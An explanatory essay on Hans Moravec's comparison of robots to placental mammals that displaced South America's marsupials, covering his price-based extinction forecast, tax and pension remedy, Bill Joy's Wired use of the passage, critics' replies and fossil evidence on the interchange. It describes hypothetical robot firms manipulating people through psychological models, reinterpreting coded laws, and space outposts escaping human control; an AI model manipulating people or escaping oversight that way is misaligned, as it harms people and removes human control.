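# Hans Moravec's comparison of robots and humans to placental and marsupial mammals

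## What did Moravec write, and what was he arguing for?

Hans Moravec, born in 1948, is a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote two books on the future of intelligent machines, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (Moravec, 1999). In the second, he compared the meeting of humans and advanced robots to the arrival of northern placental mammals in South America, where, he wrote, they wiped out nearly all the marsupials. Young placental mammals, such as dogs, deer and humans, develop for a long time in the womb and draw their food through a placenta, while young marsupials, such as opossums and kangaroos, leave the womb very early and usually finish growing in a pouch.

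Most readers know the comparison from *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* article by Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted three paragraphs of the book as evidence of what robotics might bring. These paragraphs ("the passage") cover the mammals, the free market and the protection that taxes could give, in that order.

The passage rests on Moravec's forecast that a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities would exist by 2040. His article *Rise of the Robots* estimates that the image-processing tissue in a human retina detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to match each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that tissue, so scaling by weight and rounding up gives 100 trillion instructions a second for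 a machine equal to the brain. At the 1990s rate of improvement, computers would reach that speed in thirty or forty years. In the book's preface, which Moravec (1998) posted as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book*, he predicted four generations of robot, a decade each, with abilities like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He added that progress would probably be slower than this schedule in the near future and faster in the distant future.

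### The passage step by step

Moravec begins with a general rule: a species almost never survives an encounter with a superior competitor. He supports it with one case. Ten million years ago the isthmus of Panama lay under water and kept the two Americas apart. South America, like Australia today, was a continent of marsupials, among them pouched counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. Then the isthmus rose, and within a few thousand years the northern placentals had eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials. (The fossil record contradicts parts of this history.)

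Moravec wrote that the placental mammals had only "slightly more effective" metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems. If a slight advantage can nearly eliminate a continent's native mammals, the much larger advantage he expected robots to have over humans should be at least as decisive. Biologists call the process he had in mind competitive displacement, in which a species is lost because another takes the resources it needs, rather than because it is hunted or loses its habitat.

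In the second paragraph, Moravec turned from biology to economics. He wrote that in a completely free marketplace, superior robots would "surely" affect humans as the northern placentals affected the southern marsupials, and as humans have affected countless other species. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally" driving the prices of all three beyond human reach. Unable to afford the necessities of life, biological humans would disappear without being attacked.

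The passage contains two premises. One is about natural history, that better competitors eliminate worse ones, and the other is about prices and incomes, that robot firms will outbid humans for what humans need to live. Neither follows from the other. A marsupial has no wages, land or goods to sell to a placental mammal, whereas a human may have all of these and a vote. A mistake about the marsupials would not affect the price argument either. That argument needs its own support, above all a reason to think that human incomes would not keep up with the robots' bids, and Moravec does not state one. The mammals serve as a precedent, and much of Moravec's confidence when he writes "surely" comes from them.

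In the third paragraph, Moravec limits his forecast of extinction to a completely free market, which he did not expect, at least at first. Governments compel behavior that the market would not produce, chiefly by collecting taxes. He thought that with judicious use of that power, they could support humans "in high style" on the output of robots, perhaps for a long while, so there was "probably some breathing room".

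### An older argument without the marsupials

The passage appears under the heading "The Short Run (Early 2000s)". Moravec had used the same heading five years before the book, in his June 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*. The essay's next headings are "The Medium Run (around 2050)" and "The Long Run (2100 and beyond)", so the short run seems to mean roughly the first half of the century. The essay's short-run section doesn't mention marsupials. It opens with the industrial revolution, when machines destroyed the cottage industries, enriched the factory owners and left millions of home workers competing for a few jobs. Political struggle eventually shortened working hours and spread the gains. Moravec argued that cheap and capable robots would displace labor so broadly that shorter hours could not solve the problem again, because the average working day would have to fall to practically nothing.

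Moravec saw a flaw in the idea that people might then make a living by serving and amusing one another while robots ran farming and manufacturing. A service economy works because people employed in the primary industries spend their wages on services, and service workers use that money to buy food and goods. Once robots hold all the jobs in the primary industries, the money stops returning to service workers and accumulates in those industries, because robots do not engage in frivolous consumption. In what he called the ridiculous extreme, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that no human can buy.

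In both versions humans end up unable to afford what they need, but prices move in opposite directions. In the essay, the prices of primary products plummet, and humans go without because they have no income. In the book, matter, energy and space become too expensive. Both claims can be true, since finished goods may get cheaper while land or energy gets more expensive, but they describe different problems. A pension solves a lack of income, but if humans are being outbid, it helps only for as long as it keeps pace with the bids.

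The essay also discusses shareholders, whom the passage leaves out. Moravec observed that workers can be replaced, but under existing law owners stay owners until they sell. Human owners would therefore keep drawing profits from fully automated firms and could pay other humans for services, much as feudal lords did. He doubted that this would last, because a majority with free time, good communications and the vote would not tolerate a small class of idle hereditary capitalists.

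The book appears to have grown out of this essay, and its fifth chapter has the same title. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, copied parts of that chapter from the paperback to a mailing list. Its section on the long run, on page 143, opens with the same sentence as that section in the 1993 essay. According to Joy, Moravec writes after the passage that the main human task of the century will be to secure the cooperation of the robot industries by law, which also matches the essay. The essay's argument about labor seems to have survived too. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, a review of the book, summed up its economics as the end of capitalism once the marginal value of human labor drops to zero. The likeliest reading is that Moravec already had his forecast and remedy when he added the marsupials as a vivid way to introduce his case.

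### Taxes, pensions and law-abiding companies

The essay is the fullest source for Moravec's remedy. It first mentions a proposal from the early 1980s by James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards. Albus suggested making everyone a capitalist by giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec thought the United States could reach the same end through social security. In practice that system pays retirees out of the wages of current workers, and he expected it to need money from general taxation once there were too few workers to support the postwar baby boom. That support could then grow, with corporate taxes on robot industries funding pensions and the retirement age gradually falling "towards birth", until most of the population lived on a pension. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing the retirement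 of the entire human race in its original form.

This was an odd position for someone with "free-market reflexes", as Moravec admitted in the early 1990s in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. He still called redistribution the only answer, because strong incentives to work are pointless when the best human is no match for the machines. For countries too weak to collect the tax themselves, he suggested international rules requiring robot companies to pay the local population wherever they settled. His models for the resulting life were the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers did the work robots would do, and Switzerland.

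The pension also gets money circulating again. Companies pay tax, governments hand it out, and pensioners spend it on the companies' products. Moravec expected taxes to be a corporation's largest expense in the middle of the century and "choosy human customers" to be its main source of income, so a firm would survive only by inventing things that people wanted.

All of this depends on humans keeping political control, which Moravec proposed to secure in two ways. First, only humans would vote. He saw no precedent for extending the vote to robots and few grounds for qualms about denying it, because engineers can build a robot to enjoy its role, whereas enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination. Second, the law would be written into the companies' software. In his design, a corporate mind has powerful modules that reason and plan, and much simpler ones that determine which outcomes it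 finds desirable. Legislators would write the simpler ones. He had in mind an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's three rules for fictional robots, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions and weights to settle conflicts between them. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat, but it might still find creative interpretations, so the laws would need a period of tuning. "Police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue, and antitrust clauses would split any company that grew too large. In a 1995 interview for *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, he called crafting these machines and laws the most important thing humanity would ever do.

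Moravec also pointed out a limit to the scheme. Companies would operate globally, while small communities, which he called tribes, would set the taxes and pay them out. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away and lose the revenue, and would have to learn "modesty of expectation". Competition between jurisdictions for companies therefore limits the government coercion that protects humans in the passage. Elsewhere in the essay he welcomes this pressure, because poor countries could catch up by offering industry lower taxes. He also noticed a subtler weakness, which is that firms that live by pleasing humans will build ever more accurate models of human psychology and end up steering people with small cues, as adults redirect toddlers.

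High taxes on large and dangerous plants would also push companies to move their research into space, where Moravec expected the arrangement to break down. If a parent company failed, its outpost would continue without supervision and become what he called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" in another part of the *Wired* interview that Elon University reproduces. Far from human voters, these outposts would rewrite themselves, and the laws inside them would gradually stop mattering. Any entity that fell behind its neighbors would probably be consumed for its matter and energy, and this could become the ordinary fate of humans who stayed too long on Earth. Fehlinger found the same forecast on page 145 of the book and, nine pages later, an admission that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever". Nobody collects taxes in space, so the condition that Moravec attached to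 his forecast of extinction would be met there, and the pensions would only delay the outcome.

### Why he was not alarmed

In the synopsis of *Robot* on his website, Moravec grants that robots could displace humans from existence "rather quickly", but says this alarms him less than it does many people. He regards the machines as humanity's offspring, or "mind children", and as its best hope for a long-term future. He argues that humans should give them every advantage and bow out when they can no longer contribute. Before then, humans could have a comfortable retirement. Just as some children can be persuaded to care for elderly parents, "tame" superintelligences could be created to support humans for a while, given advance planning and diligent upkeep. Moravec nonetheless thinks the future belongs to the "wild" ones.

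Moravec's use of family language for robots rests on his theory of inheritance. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he wrote that humans have both a biological heredity, carried by DNA, and a cultural one, passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. Culture changes far faster than DNA. Once machines can carry it forward without human help, something he considered human will continue even if human bodies do not. Moravec had this idea at least ten years before he made the marsupial comparison. In *Mind Children*, he had already predicted that human DNA would lose "the evolutionary race" to a new kind of competitor and become redundant.

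In the 1993 essay, people could also become robots if they gave up their legal standing as humans, their pensions, the vote and residence on Earth. In return, they would receive a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space.

Moravec did not think refusing to build the machines was a real option. At a panel discussion titled *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, where Joy also spoke, Moravec put the chance of stopping such technologies at "essentially zero", because any firm that improves a process slightly grows at the expense of one that does not. He recalled a slogan from American industry in the 1980s, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate".

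The comparison of robots to humanity's children presents them as heirs rather than rivals, which fits poorly with the comparison to mammals. The northern placentals were not the offspring of the marsupials they met, and their success preserved nothing of the marsupials. The price argument does not depend on either comparison, since it concerns only whether biological humans can afford to live. Whether their replacement would be a loss is a question of value, so a reader can accept the whole forecast and still reject the consolation of having heirs. Some readers had already done so. In the book, as quoted by Easton (1999) in *The Reference Library*, Moravec recalls that among many kind reviews of *Mind Children*, an angry few had used words like "nightmare" and "immoral".

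## How did Bill Joy use the passage, and how did readers answer?

Bill Joy, known to programmers for his work on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems when *Wired* published his article. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could drive humans extinct, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could misuse the technologies without rare materials or large facilities. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant stopping development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

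### The Unabomber's argument and Moravec's

That thesis does not use Moravec's argument about prices, and Joy came to the passage through another writer. In the autumn of 1998, he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It contained a long extract that starts from the assumption that machines can do everything better than people. Readers learn only on the next page that its author is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw "some merit" in the reasoning. He began showing the extract to friends and watching how they reacted when they learned who had written it.

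Joy found Moravec's book at about the same time, and it gave him more material to try on his friends. He introduced the passage as "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". In the article, a few paragraphs, partly about unintended consequences such as antibiotic resistance, separate the Kaczynski and Moravec quotations.

Kaczynski considered two cases. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society becomes too complex for humans to run and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a small elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. It might kill the masses, or lower their birth rate until they die out. A kinder elite would keep them healthy, fed and busy with hobbies, and Kaczynski compared people living this way to domestic animals.

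Kaczynski and Moravec both start from machines that make human work unnecessary, and neither needs the machines to seize power. Beyond that, Moravec gives Kaczynski little support. Kaczynski was concerned with who makes decisions and which humans hold power, while Moravec was concerned with what humans can afford. Kaczynski does not describe robot firms bidding up the price of land, and Moravec's argument would work even if people could turn the machines off. Moravec's remedy is a population living well on taxes from robot industries, which in material terms is what Kaczynski's kind elite provides. This is the closest match between the two, though Joy did not point it out. Moravec considered such a life a comfortable retirement, while Kaczynski considered it a loss of freedom.

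### What Joy kept and what he left out

Joy quoted all three paragraphs, the reassuring one as well as the frightening ones, including the taxes and Moravec's "perhaps for a long while". Immediately afterwards he called it "a textbook dystopia" and said Moravec was "just getting wound up". He then mentioned Moravec's plan to keep the robot industries cooperative by law, and Moravec's warning about how dangerous a human could be once turned into a superintelligent robot. He concluded that, in Moravec's view, "humans clearly face extinction".

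Moravec proposed the taxes in the third paragraph as a policy, but they look like a short delay before the end once Joy has called the whole passage a dystopia. Joy reduced the legal scheme to laws decreeing that robots be "nice", with a footnote listing Asimov's three laws of robotics. He did not discuss whether the taxes could work, although they are the only measure in the passage that a government could take.

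Joy also treated "robots will succeed us" and "humans face extinction" as the same claim. That is a fair summary of what Moravec expected for biological humans in the long run, but it leaves out that Moravec welcomed the successors as humanity's children. Joy rejected that idea later in the article, when he discussed moving human minds into machines and wrote that "the robots would in no sense be our children". He did not mention there that Moravec disagreed.

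Joy named Moravec four more times, once only in passing. He expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for "the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". Near the end, he cited both men for the idea that humans might need to leave Earth by the middle of the century. In between, he wrote that Moravec believes "we may well not survive the encounter with the superior robot species". That wording echoes the passage's opening rule about species and superior competitors, but leaves out the free market, the prices and the taxes. Joy was therefore the first to retell the passage without its conditions, though he quoted them in full in the same article.

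The shorter version suited Joy's case better because his main worry was self-replication. He thought it "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He also quoted the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler on artificial "plants" that could out-compete real ones and crowd the biosphere with inedible leaves. Moravec's price argument doesn't depend on self-replication, since firms could buy robots from an ordinary factory and still outbid people for land and energy.

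### Letters to *Wired*

Some early readers were more interested in the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, than in Moravec. According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had "pounced" on the Kaczynski extract. In July 2000 *Wired* printed about ten pages of letters from 85 readers. In the mailing-list post *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a disappointed supporter of new technology counted most of the letters as favorable to Joy.

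Several letters in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) discussed the replacement of humans by machines. George Dyson, a historian of computing whom Joy had quoted, thought that machines were incorporating people rather than replacing them. Michael Lyons, a corporate lawyer, objected to treating computers as a force of evolution. If a virus killed everyone tomorrow, he wrote, biological evolution would continue but the "evolution" of computers would stop, so humans still controlled it. He qualified this with the word "yet", and Moravec's passage is about a later time, when robot industries run themselves. Gregory Stock, who directed a program on medicine and technology at UCLA, was closer to Moravec, writing that if machines one day transcended humans, "so be it".

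One letter addressed the biology. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who was mainly defending genetically modified crops, agreed with Joy that one species can best another, but said that this never happens "as a runaway", because competition from something else always brings the new top species back into balance. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the balance comes too late for the species that has already lost. If northern cats kept northern dogs in check, that would not help a marsupial whose food both were eating. In Moravec's economic version, competition among the robot firms pushes prices beyond what humans can afford, so the same competition that keeps the winners in balance harms humans. Easterbrook also allowed one possible exception, human intellect, which Moravec expected robots to surpass.

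### Could humans keep up?

Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had written a master's thesis on self-replicating machines, replied most directly. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000), he reproduced Joy's article and inserted his own comments, including some within the passage. He accused both Moravec and Kaczynski of posing a false choice between humans and machines. He argued that anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it into a machine could use the same knowledge to improve human intelligence. He also asked why being human should require DNA and "wet biochemistry".

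The first half of this reply could weaken Moravec's forecast only if improved humans keep up with robots well enough to earn what they need. Toth-Fejel gave no reason to expect that, and a brain that must stay alive while it is upgraded may be harder to improve than a machine designed for upgrades. In the second half, Toth-Fejel in effect concedes much of the point, since Moravec's forecast was about biological humans and he too had described people becoming robots. The forecast would still come true if humans survived only by giving up their biology.

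Toth-Fejel was gloomier than Moravec about the taxes. Moravec hoped they would support people for a long while, but Toth-Fejel commented that a long time is "about 18 months", provided that Moore's law and Moravec's other assumptions hold. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, commonly given as 18 months. Toth-Fejel showed no calculation, and the number is hard to take literally. A doubling of computer power might make robots much cleverer than the people taxing them, but it could also raise the output available to tax. The taxes would stop protecting people when governments could no longer collect them, and that date doesn't depend on chip speeds alone. His remark works better as a warning that laws written for one generation of machines might soon have to be applied to a far more capable one.

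He had a more hopeful answer to Moravec's laws for robots. He thought truly intelligent robots would work out the Ten Commandments for themselves, including the duty to honor their parents and the ban on killing. The ban on killing does not cover Moravec's case, because a firm that outbids a family for farmland does not kill them. The duty to honor parents might cover it, if it required the robots to support people who could no longer pay.

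Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, also expected humans to change. The institute favored using technology to overcome human limits. In its *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More suggested that Joy had chosen Moravec as his authority on artificial intelligence perhaps because Moravec's view was "the most frightening available". More preferred Kurzweil's forecast, in which people gradually add computers to their own bodies and minds. He complained that Joy never discussed it, but Joy did so briefly and doubted that the result would still be human. More went further than Toth-Fejel by including "economic interweaving" of machines with human organizations, which at least addresses how people would earn a living. He did not explain who would own the machines or what unimproved humans would live on.

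### Could society organize against it?

In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accused Joy of tunnel vision. They argued that forecasters extend the path of a technology and forget the governments, courts, consumers and movements that redirect it. In 1974, nuclear experts predicted some 4,000 American power plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running by then. Genetically modified food seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but protests, boycotts and regulators slowed it within a few years.

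Brown and Duguid also gave an example from ecology. An Australasian seaweed was spreading over the sea floor off France and California, and the species it threatened, mainly other seaweeds, were "incapable of collective, corrective action". The same was true of the marsupials, which could not tax the placental mammals or pass a law against them, but humans can organize. Brown and Duguid were answering Joy's fear of self-replication, but this is also their best point against Moravec's passage. Moravec had partly anticipated it, since his third paragraph is about a society using its government to override the market. The remaining disagreement is over how long such control would last. Examples of societies restraining nuclear plants and crops do not settle it, since neither could outthink its regulators.

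Brown and Duguid also doubted that robots would become rivals at all. They reported that experts at the Humanoids 2000 conference at MIT had rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five, and the collective answer was zero. The rating, which was not a probability, reflected what people who built humanoid robots believed in 2000, and their expertise did not cover wages or land prices. Zero was also a very confident answer, because "eventually" sets no end date.

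Brown and Duguid's reasons for doubt have aged badly. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. AI systems now learn from huge collections of text, hold long conversations and write complex software, sometimes working in teams. The same supposed limits led Brown and Duguid to expect that software agents would complement people by doing what people do badly. Their argument about institutions does not depend on those limits and has lasted better.

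### Moravec's answer at Stanford

Moravec had a chance to respond on April 1, 2000, when he and Joy spoke at a Stanford symposium organized by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The symposium took its theme from the books that Kurzweil and Moravec had published in 1999, according to the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*. In the transcript, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, Moravec attributes much of the worry to "a fear of change".

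He then turned to Joy's fear that individuals would misuse the new technologies. He said that dynamite essentially reproduces itself, because people pass on the knowledge of how to make it. Society has developed ways to counter it, much as organisms evolved immune systems. An engineered disease might do considerable damage, he said, but the world would then mobilize a thousand times as many people to fight it as had created it. He added that people could escape disease altogether by becoming non-biological. He spent most of the remaining time on household robots, beginning with a vacuum cleaner that would map the home. An audience member's report, also titled *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, described him in the later discussion as "totally gleeful" about what robots might do.

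In the talk, Moravec neither defended nor withdrew the passage, and he did not mention marsupials, prices or taxes. The defenses he described work against attackers, but in his own scenario nobody attacks, so there is no pathogen to identify or bomber to catch. He seems not to have published a reply to Joy's use of the passage or written to *Wired*.

### What drops out in retelling

Other writers shortened the passage as Joy had. In her magazine column *Joy, to the World*, the journalist Virginia Postrel attacked Joy's article as a "childish manifesto". She summarized Moravec as saying that robots will outcompete people for resources until people cannot afford food, water or land, just as placental mammals wiped out the marsupials. Her summary omits his references to a completely free market and to taxes, which makes his conditional forecast unconditional. It also has the robots compete with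 humans, whereas Moravec's robot firms compete with one another and humans lose out incidentally. This change makes the economics look more like the biology than it did in Moravec's version.

More's account kept an early period in which people harness the machines for human benefit, but left out market competition. In the most pessimistic version he described, superintelligent machines might remove humans "as an annoyance", as in the *Terminator* films. Moravec's robot firms would need no such motive, because they could price people out without noticing them.

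*Bill Joy to the World*, a post on the website of the writer Andrew Tobias, reprinted part of Joy's article but replaced the lines introducing Moravec and his book with an ellipsis. The excerpt therefore goes directly from Joy's remark about confronting the reasoning of Kaczynski, the Unabomber, to the sentence about biological species and superior competitors. As a result, the marsupial example seems to be Kaczynski's.

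## Did placental mammals wipe out South America's marsupials?

Moravec's history of South America resembles an explanation that many paleontologists once accepted. Later researchers have confirmed that sea separated North and South America ten million years ago, and that northern mammals did much better in the south than southern mammals did in the north. But they disagree with him about which animals lived in South America and how long the change took. He attributed the losses to competition from the newcomers, but recent studies have found little sign of that, even among the large predators that fit his account best.

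### The land bridge and the "few thousand years"

O'Dea and colleagues (2016), in *Formation of the Isthmus of Panama*, reviewed evidence from rocks, fossils and genes and concluded that land emerged gradually and closed the gap about 2.8 million years ago. Two studies from 2015 had dated the closure much earlier, one of them to 15 million years ago, according to Earth Magazine's *Panama's isthmus stays 3 million years young*. O'Dea and colleagues judged the evidence for an older isthmus inconclusive. If the earlier date were right, Moravec would also be wrong about the sea between the continents.

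Animals began crossing before the bridge was complete, and biologists call all the crossings, before and after, the Great American Interchange. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) collects 325 records of crossings, 245 of them by mammals, from 87 publications. Crossings were sporadic from 23 million years ago and continuous from about 15 million, and they became much more frequent in the last five million years or so, as the climate cooled. The change in the continent's mammals as a whole therefore took millions of years. A single species may have vanished within a few thousand years, but fossils rarely date an extinction closely enough to tell.

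### Which animals lived there

South America had many native placental mammals. They included sloths, anteaters, armadillos, several extinct groups of hoofed mammals, and monkeys and rodents whose ancestors came from Africa some 40 million years ago (Christine Janis, The Conversation, 2020). *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022) lists the continent's known fossil species from the last 66 million years, including 477 native hoofed mammals and 397 sloths, anteaters and armadillos, but only 264 marsupials and their close relatives.

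Moravec's pouched "deers" are therefore doubtful, because the animals that lived like deer were mostly hoofed placentals. His "rats" are reasonable, since many small marsupials lived there. His "tigers" fit the sparassodonts, meat-eating mammals that ranged from 250 grams to more than 200 kilograms. One of the last, *Thylacosmilus atrox*, weighed about 120 kilograms and had saber teeth. Sparassodonts were close relatives of marsupials rather than marsupials themselves, but that hardly affects Moravec's point.

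The native placentals matter more, because many of them disappeared too. The two best-known groups of native hoofed mammals, the litopterns and notoungulates, were losing species by the middle of the Miocene, which lasted from 23 to 5.3 million years ago, and no native hoofed group survives. Because these animals were placentals, the superiority of placental bodies cannot be the whole explanation for the extinctions.

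Many marsupial species still live in South America. Moreno Bofarull, Arias Royo and colleagues (2008), in *Influence of continental history on the ecological specialization and macroevolutionary processes*, counted 879 living species of South American land mammal, of which 65 are marsupials: 59 opossums, five shrew opossums and the monito del monte, a small animal of the southern forests. One opossum, the Virginia opossum, lives alongside placental mammals across much of the eastern United States.

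### Why the sparassodonts disappeared

The sparassodonts are the best case for Moravec's explanation, because northern cats and dogs later filled similar predatory roles in the same places. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry*, cite George Gaylord Simpson's 1980 book *Splendid Isolation* for the proposal that placental carnivores from the north outcompeted the sparassodonts. Moravec therefore shared this view with one of the most influential paleontologists of the twentieth century. Janis described the older view as one of "superior northerners" and "inferior southerners" that owed something to colonialism. There were doubts before Moravec's book, too. According to Tarquini and colleagues, Larry Marshall could not determine in his pioneering 1977 study of South American predators whether newcomers had displaced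 the sparassodonts or had taken over roles that were already vacant.

One group could have displaced the other through competition only if both lived at the same time and in the same places and ate similar food. Timing is the easiest to check. Tarquini and colleagues estimated how fast sparassodont species formed and died out, using 66 species and a statistical method that allows for gaps in the fossil record. In *New radiometric 40Ar–39Ar dates and faunistic analyses refine evolutionary dynamics* (2021), Prevosti, Romano and colleagues dated the fossil-bearing layers of Argentina's Atlantic coast by measuring argon in glassy fragments, probably produced by meteorite impacts. The results of the two studies and the date of the land bridge give the following sequence.

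| Millions of years ago | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 17 | Sparassodont species begin dying out faster than new ones form | Tarquini and colleagues |
| 7.2 to 6.0 | Relatives of the raccoon, among the first northern carnivores, reach Argentina | Prevosti and colleagues |
| About 3 | Last known sparassodonts | Prevosti and colleagues |
| About 2.8 | The land bridge is complete | O'Dea and colleagues |
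| After the last sparassodonts | Weasels, dogs and cats arrive | Tarquini and colleagues |

The sparassodonts began to decline about ten million years before any northern carnivore arrived. The raccoon relatives ate plants as well as meat, so they were poor rivals for animals that lived mainly by hunting, and their arrival did not raise the sparassodonts' extinction rate. Carrillo and colleagues date the final extinction even earlier, to between 4.5 and 3.3 million years ago.

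The end of the sequence is less certain than the beginning, because a group usually survives past its last known fossil and a newcomer usually arrives before its first. A few late sparassodonts may therefore have met a few early dogs or cats. Such encounters could have eliminated the last sparassodonts, but they could not have caused a decline that had already lasted some 14 million years.

Tarquini and colleagues also tested for competition directly. They compared the rates at which sparassodont species formed and died out with the diversity of other animals and with changes in climate, sea level and the height of the Andes. The number of placental carnivore species had no detectable effect on either rate, and neither did the number of species of meat-eating opossums or terror birds, which were large flightless predators. Sparassodonts died out faster when there were fewer kinds of certain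 prey, such as litopterns. New species formed more often when the air held more carbon dioxide, and one of the two main analyses linked the rise of a section of the Andes to faster extinction.

These are correlations, and predator and prey may have declined together because both needed a warm climate. But the climate explanation has some support from terror birds. Prevosti and colleagues found that the larger ones disappeared at about the same time as the last sparassodonts, and a placental advantage in raising young would not explain why both vanished together.

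Tarquini and colleagues suggest how reproduction could still have mattered. Marsupials grow mostly while nursing, so mothers need reliable food and water for a long time. This need could have made sparassodonts vulnerable as the rising Andes dried the continent and the world cooled. Moravec would then have been partly right about the weakness, but a drier climate would have made it harmful even without competition.

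Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction*, asked whether the saber-toothed *Thylacosmilus* could have shared its range with *Smilodon*, the saber-toothed cat from the north. They used temperature and rainfall estimates for fossil sites to measure how much the species' preferred climates overlapped, from zero (no overlap) to one (identical). The overlap was 0.1 with *Smilodon populator*, the more widespread cat in South America, and 0.34 with *Smilodon fatalis*. The second figure is more than chance would produce, but all known *Thylacosmilus* fossils come from Argentina, where nobody has found *S. fatalis*.

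That comparison rests on very few fossils: 12 records of *Thylacosmilus*, ten of *S. fatalis* and six of *S. populator*. Two animals that lived in similar climates could have lived together but may not have, and a difference in climate means only that they probably lived apart. The result agrees with the other evidence but would be weak on its own. *Thylacosmilus* also tolerated a narrower range of climates on three of the four measures, which would have made it vulnerable to change. However, when a species has few known fossils, its range tends to look narrower than it was.

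Placental carnivores do seem to have had one advantage, which was a wider range of forms and diets. Croft, Engelman and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and disparity of sparassodonts (Metatheria) reveal non-analogue nature*, compared body mass and 16 features of the teeth across living and extinct meat-eaters. The 41 kinds of sparassodont covered only about 15 percent of the range of forms that 40 placental carnivores cover in South America today. At Santa Cruz, a rich Miocene fossil site in Argentina, every sparassodont seems to have lived almost entirely on meat. In communities on other continents, between half and two-thirds of the carnivores did so.

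Croft and colleagues think the way marsupials and their relatives replace their teeth may have limited the shapes those teeth could evolve. If so, placental carnivores had a more adaptable design, which is perhaps the best support in these studies for Moravec's belief in placental superiority. This would help explain why placental carnivores later diversified so widely, but it isn't evidence that they drove out the sparassodonts. Croft and colleagues called competition "an unsatisfactory explanation" for the extinction and considered the cause unknown.

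### Why the north still came out ahead

Moravec was right that the exchange was lopsided. According to Carrillo and colleagues, 45 percent of living South American mammal genera (groups of closely related species) descend from northern immigrants. In North America outside the tropics, only 10 percent descend from southern immigrants. The figure rises to 37 percent if Central America is included, so southern mammals did much better in the tropics than farther north.

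Carrillo and colleagues tested four explanations with 19,878 fossil records. Northern mammals might have crossed more readily, split into new genera faster after arriving, or started from a larger pool of animals, or more of the southern natives might have died out. Crossing rates were nearly equal, and immigrants formed new genera at similar rates on both continents, but extinction differed. Between the late Miocene and the Pliocene (5.3 to 2.6 million years ago), the number of native genera fell by 52 percent in South America and by 25 percent in North America. The larger loss in South America left fewer animals to go north.

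It is harder to say what killed the native southern mammals. The Pliocene ended shortly after the land bridge formed, and Carrillo and colleagues treated it as a single period, so we cannot tell from their numbers which extinctions came before the main northern arrivals and which came after. Most of their southern fossils from the Pliocene come from the Argentine Pampas, where 37 percent of genera died out about 3.3 million years ago, just after a meteorite impact and during a shift to a cooler, drier climate. Animals in the tropics, where fossils are scarce, may have fared differently. Carrillo told Azar (2020) that calling the southern mammals less competitive was "an oversimplified version of what happened".

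Northern mammals may also have harmed southern ones by eating them. Faurby and Svenning (2016), in *The asymmetry in the Great American Biotic Interchange in mammals*, reasoned that southern mammals had evolved without effective mammalian predators. If predators were the problem, the southern mammals that succeeded in the north should have been those that were hard to catch. Once they included extinct species, they found that large animals and tree-dwellers had colonized North America more successfully. Northern mammals moving south showed no such pattern. The argument requires sparassodonts to have been much less dangerous than cats and dogs, which is plausible but hard to establish for extinct animals.

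Carrillo and colleagues also consider predation a more plausible explanation than competition for the decline of the native hoofed mammals. Northern deer, camels and their relatives had evolved alongside placental carnivores and might have coped better with these predators. If so, northern placentals caused some of the losses, as Moravec claimed, but by hunting rather than by the competitive displacement his comparison relies on.

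### Do species "almost never survive" superior competitors?

Moravec's general rule could hold even if he chose a bad example. The first problem with the rule is the word "superior". If the superior competitor is defined as the one that survives, the rule is true by definition and predicts nothing. It needs a separate measure of superiority, such as getting more food from the same land.

Ecologists' competitive exclusion principle is narrower. It holds that two species with identical niches cannot coexist indefinitely. A niche is the combination of food, space and conditions that a species depends on. A weaker competitor can still persist on food or in places that the stronger one uses less.

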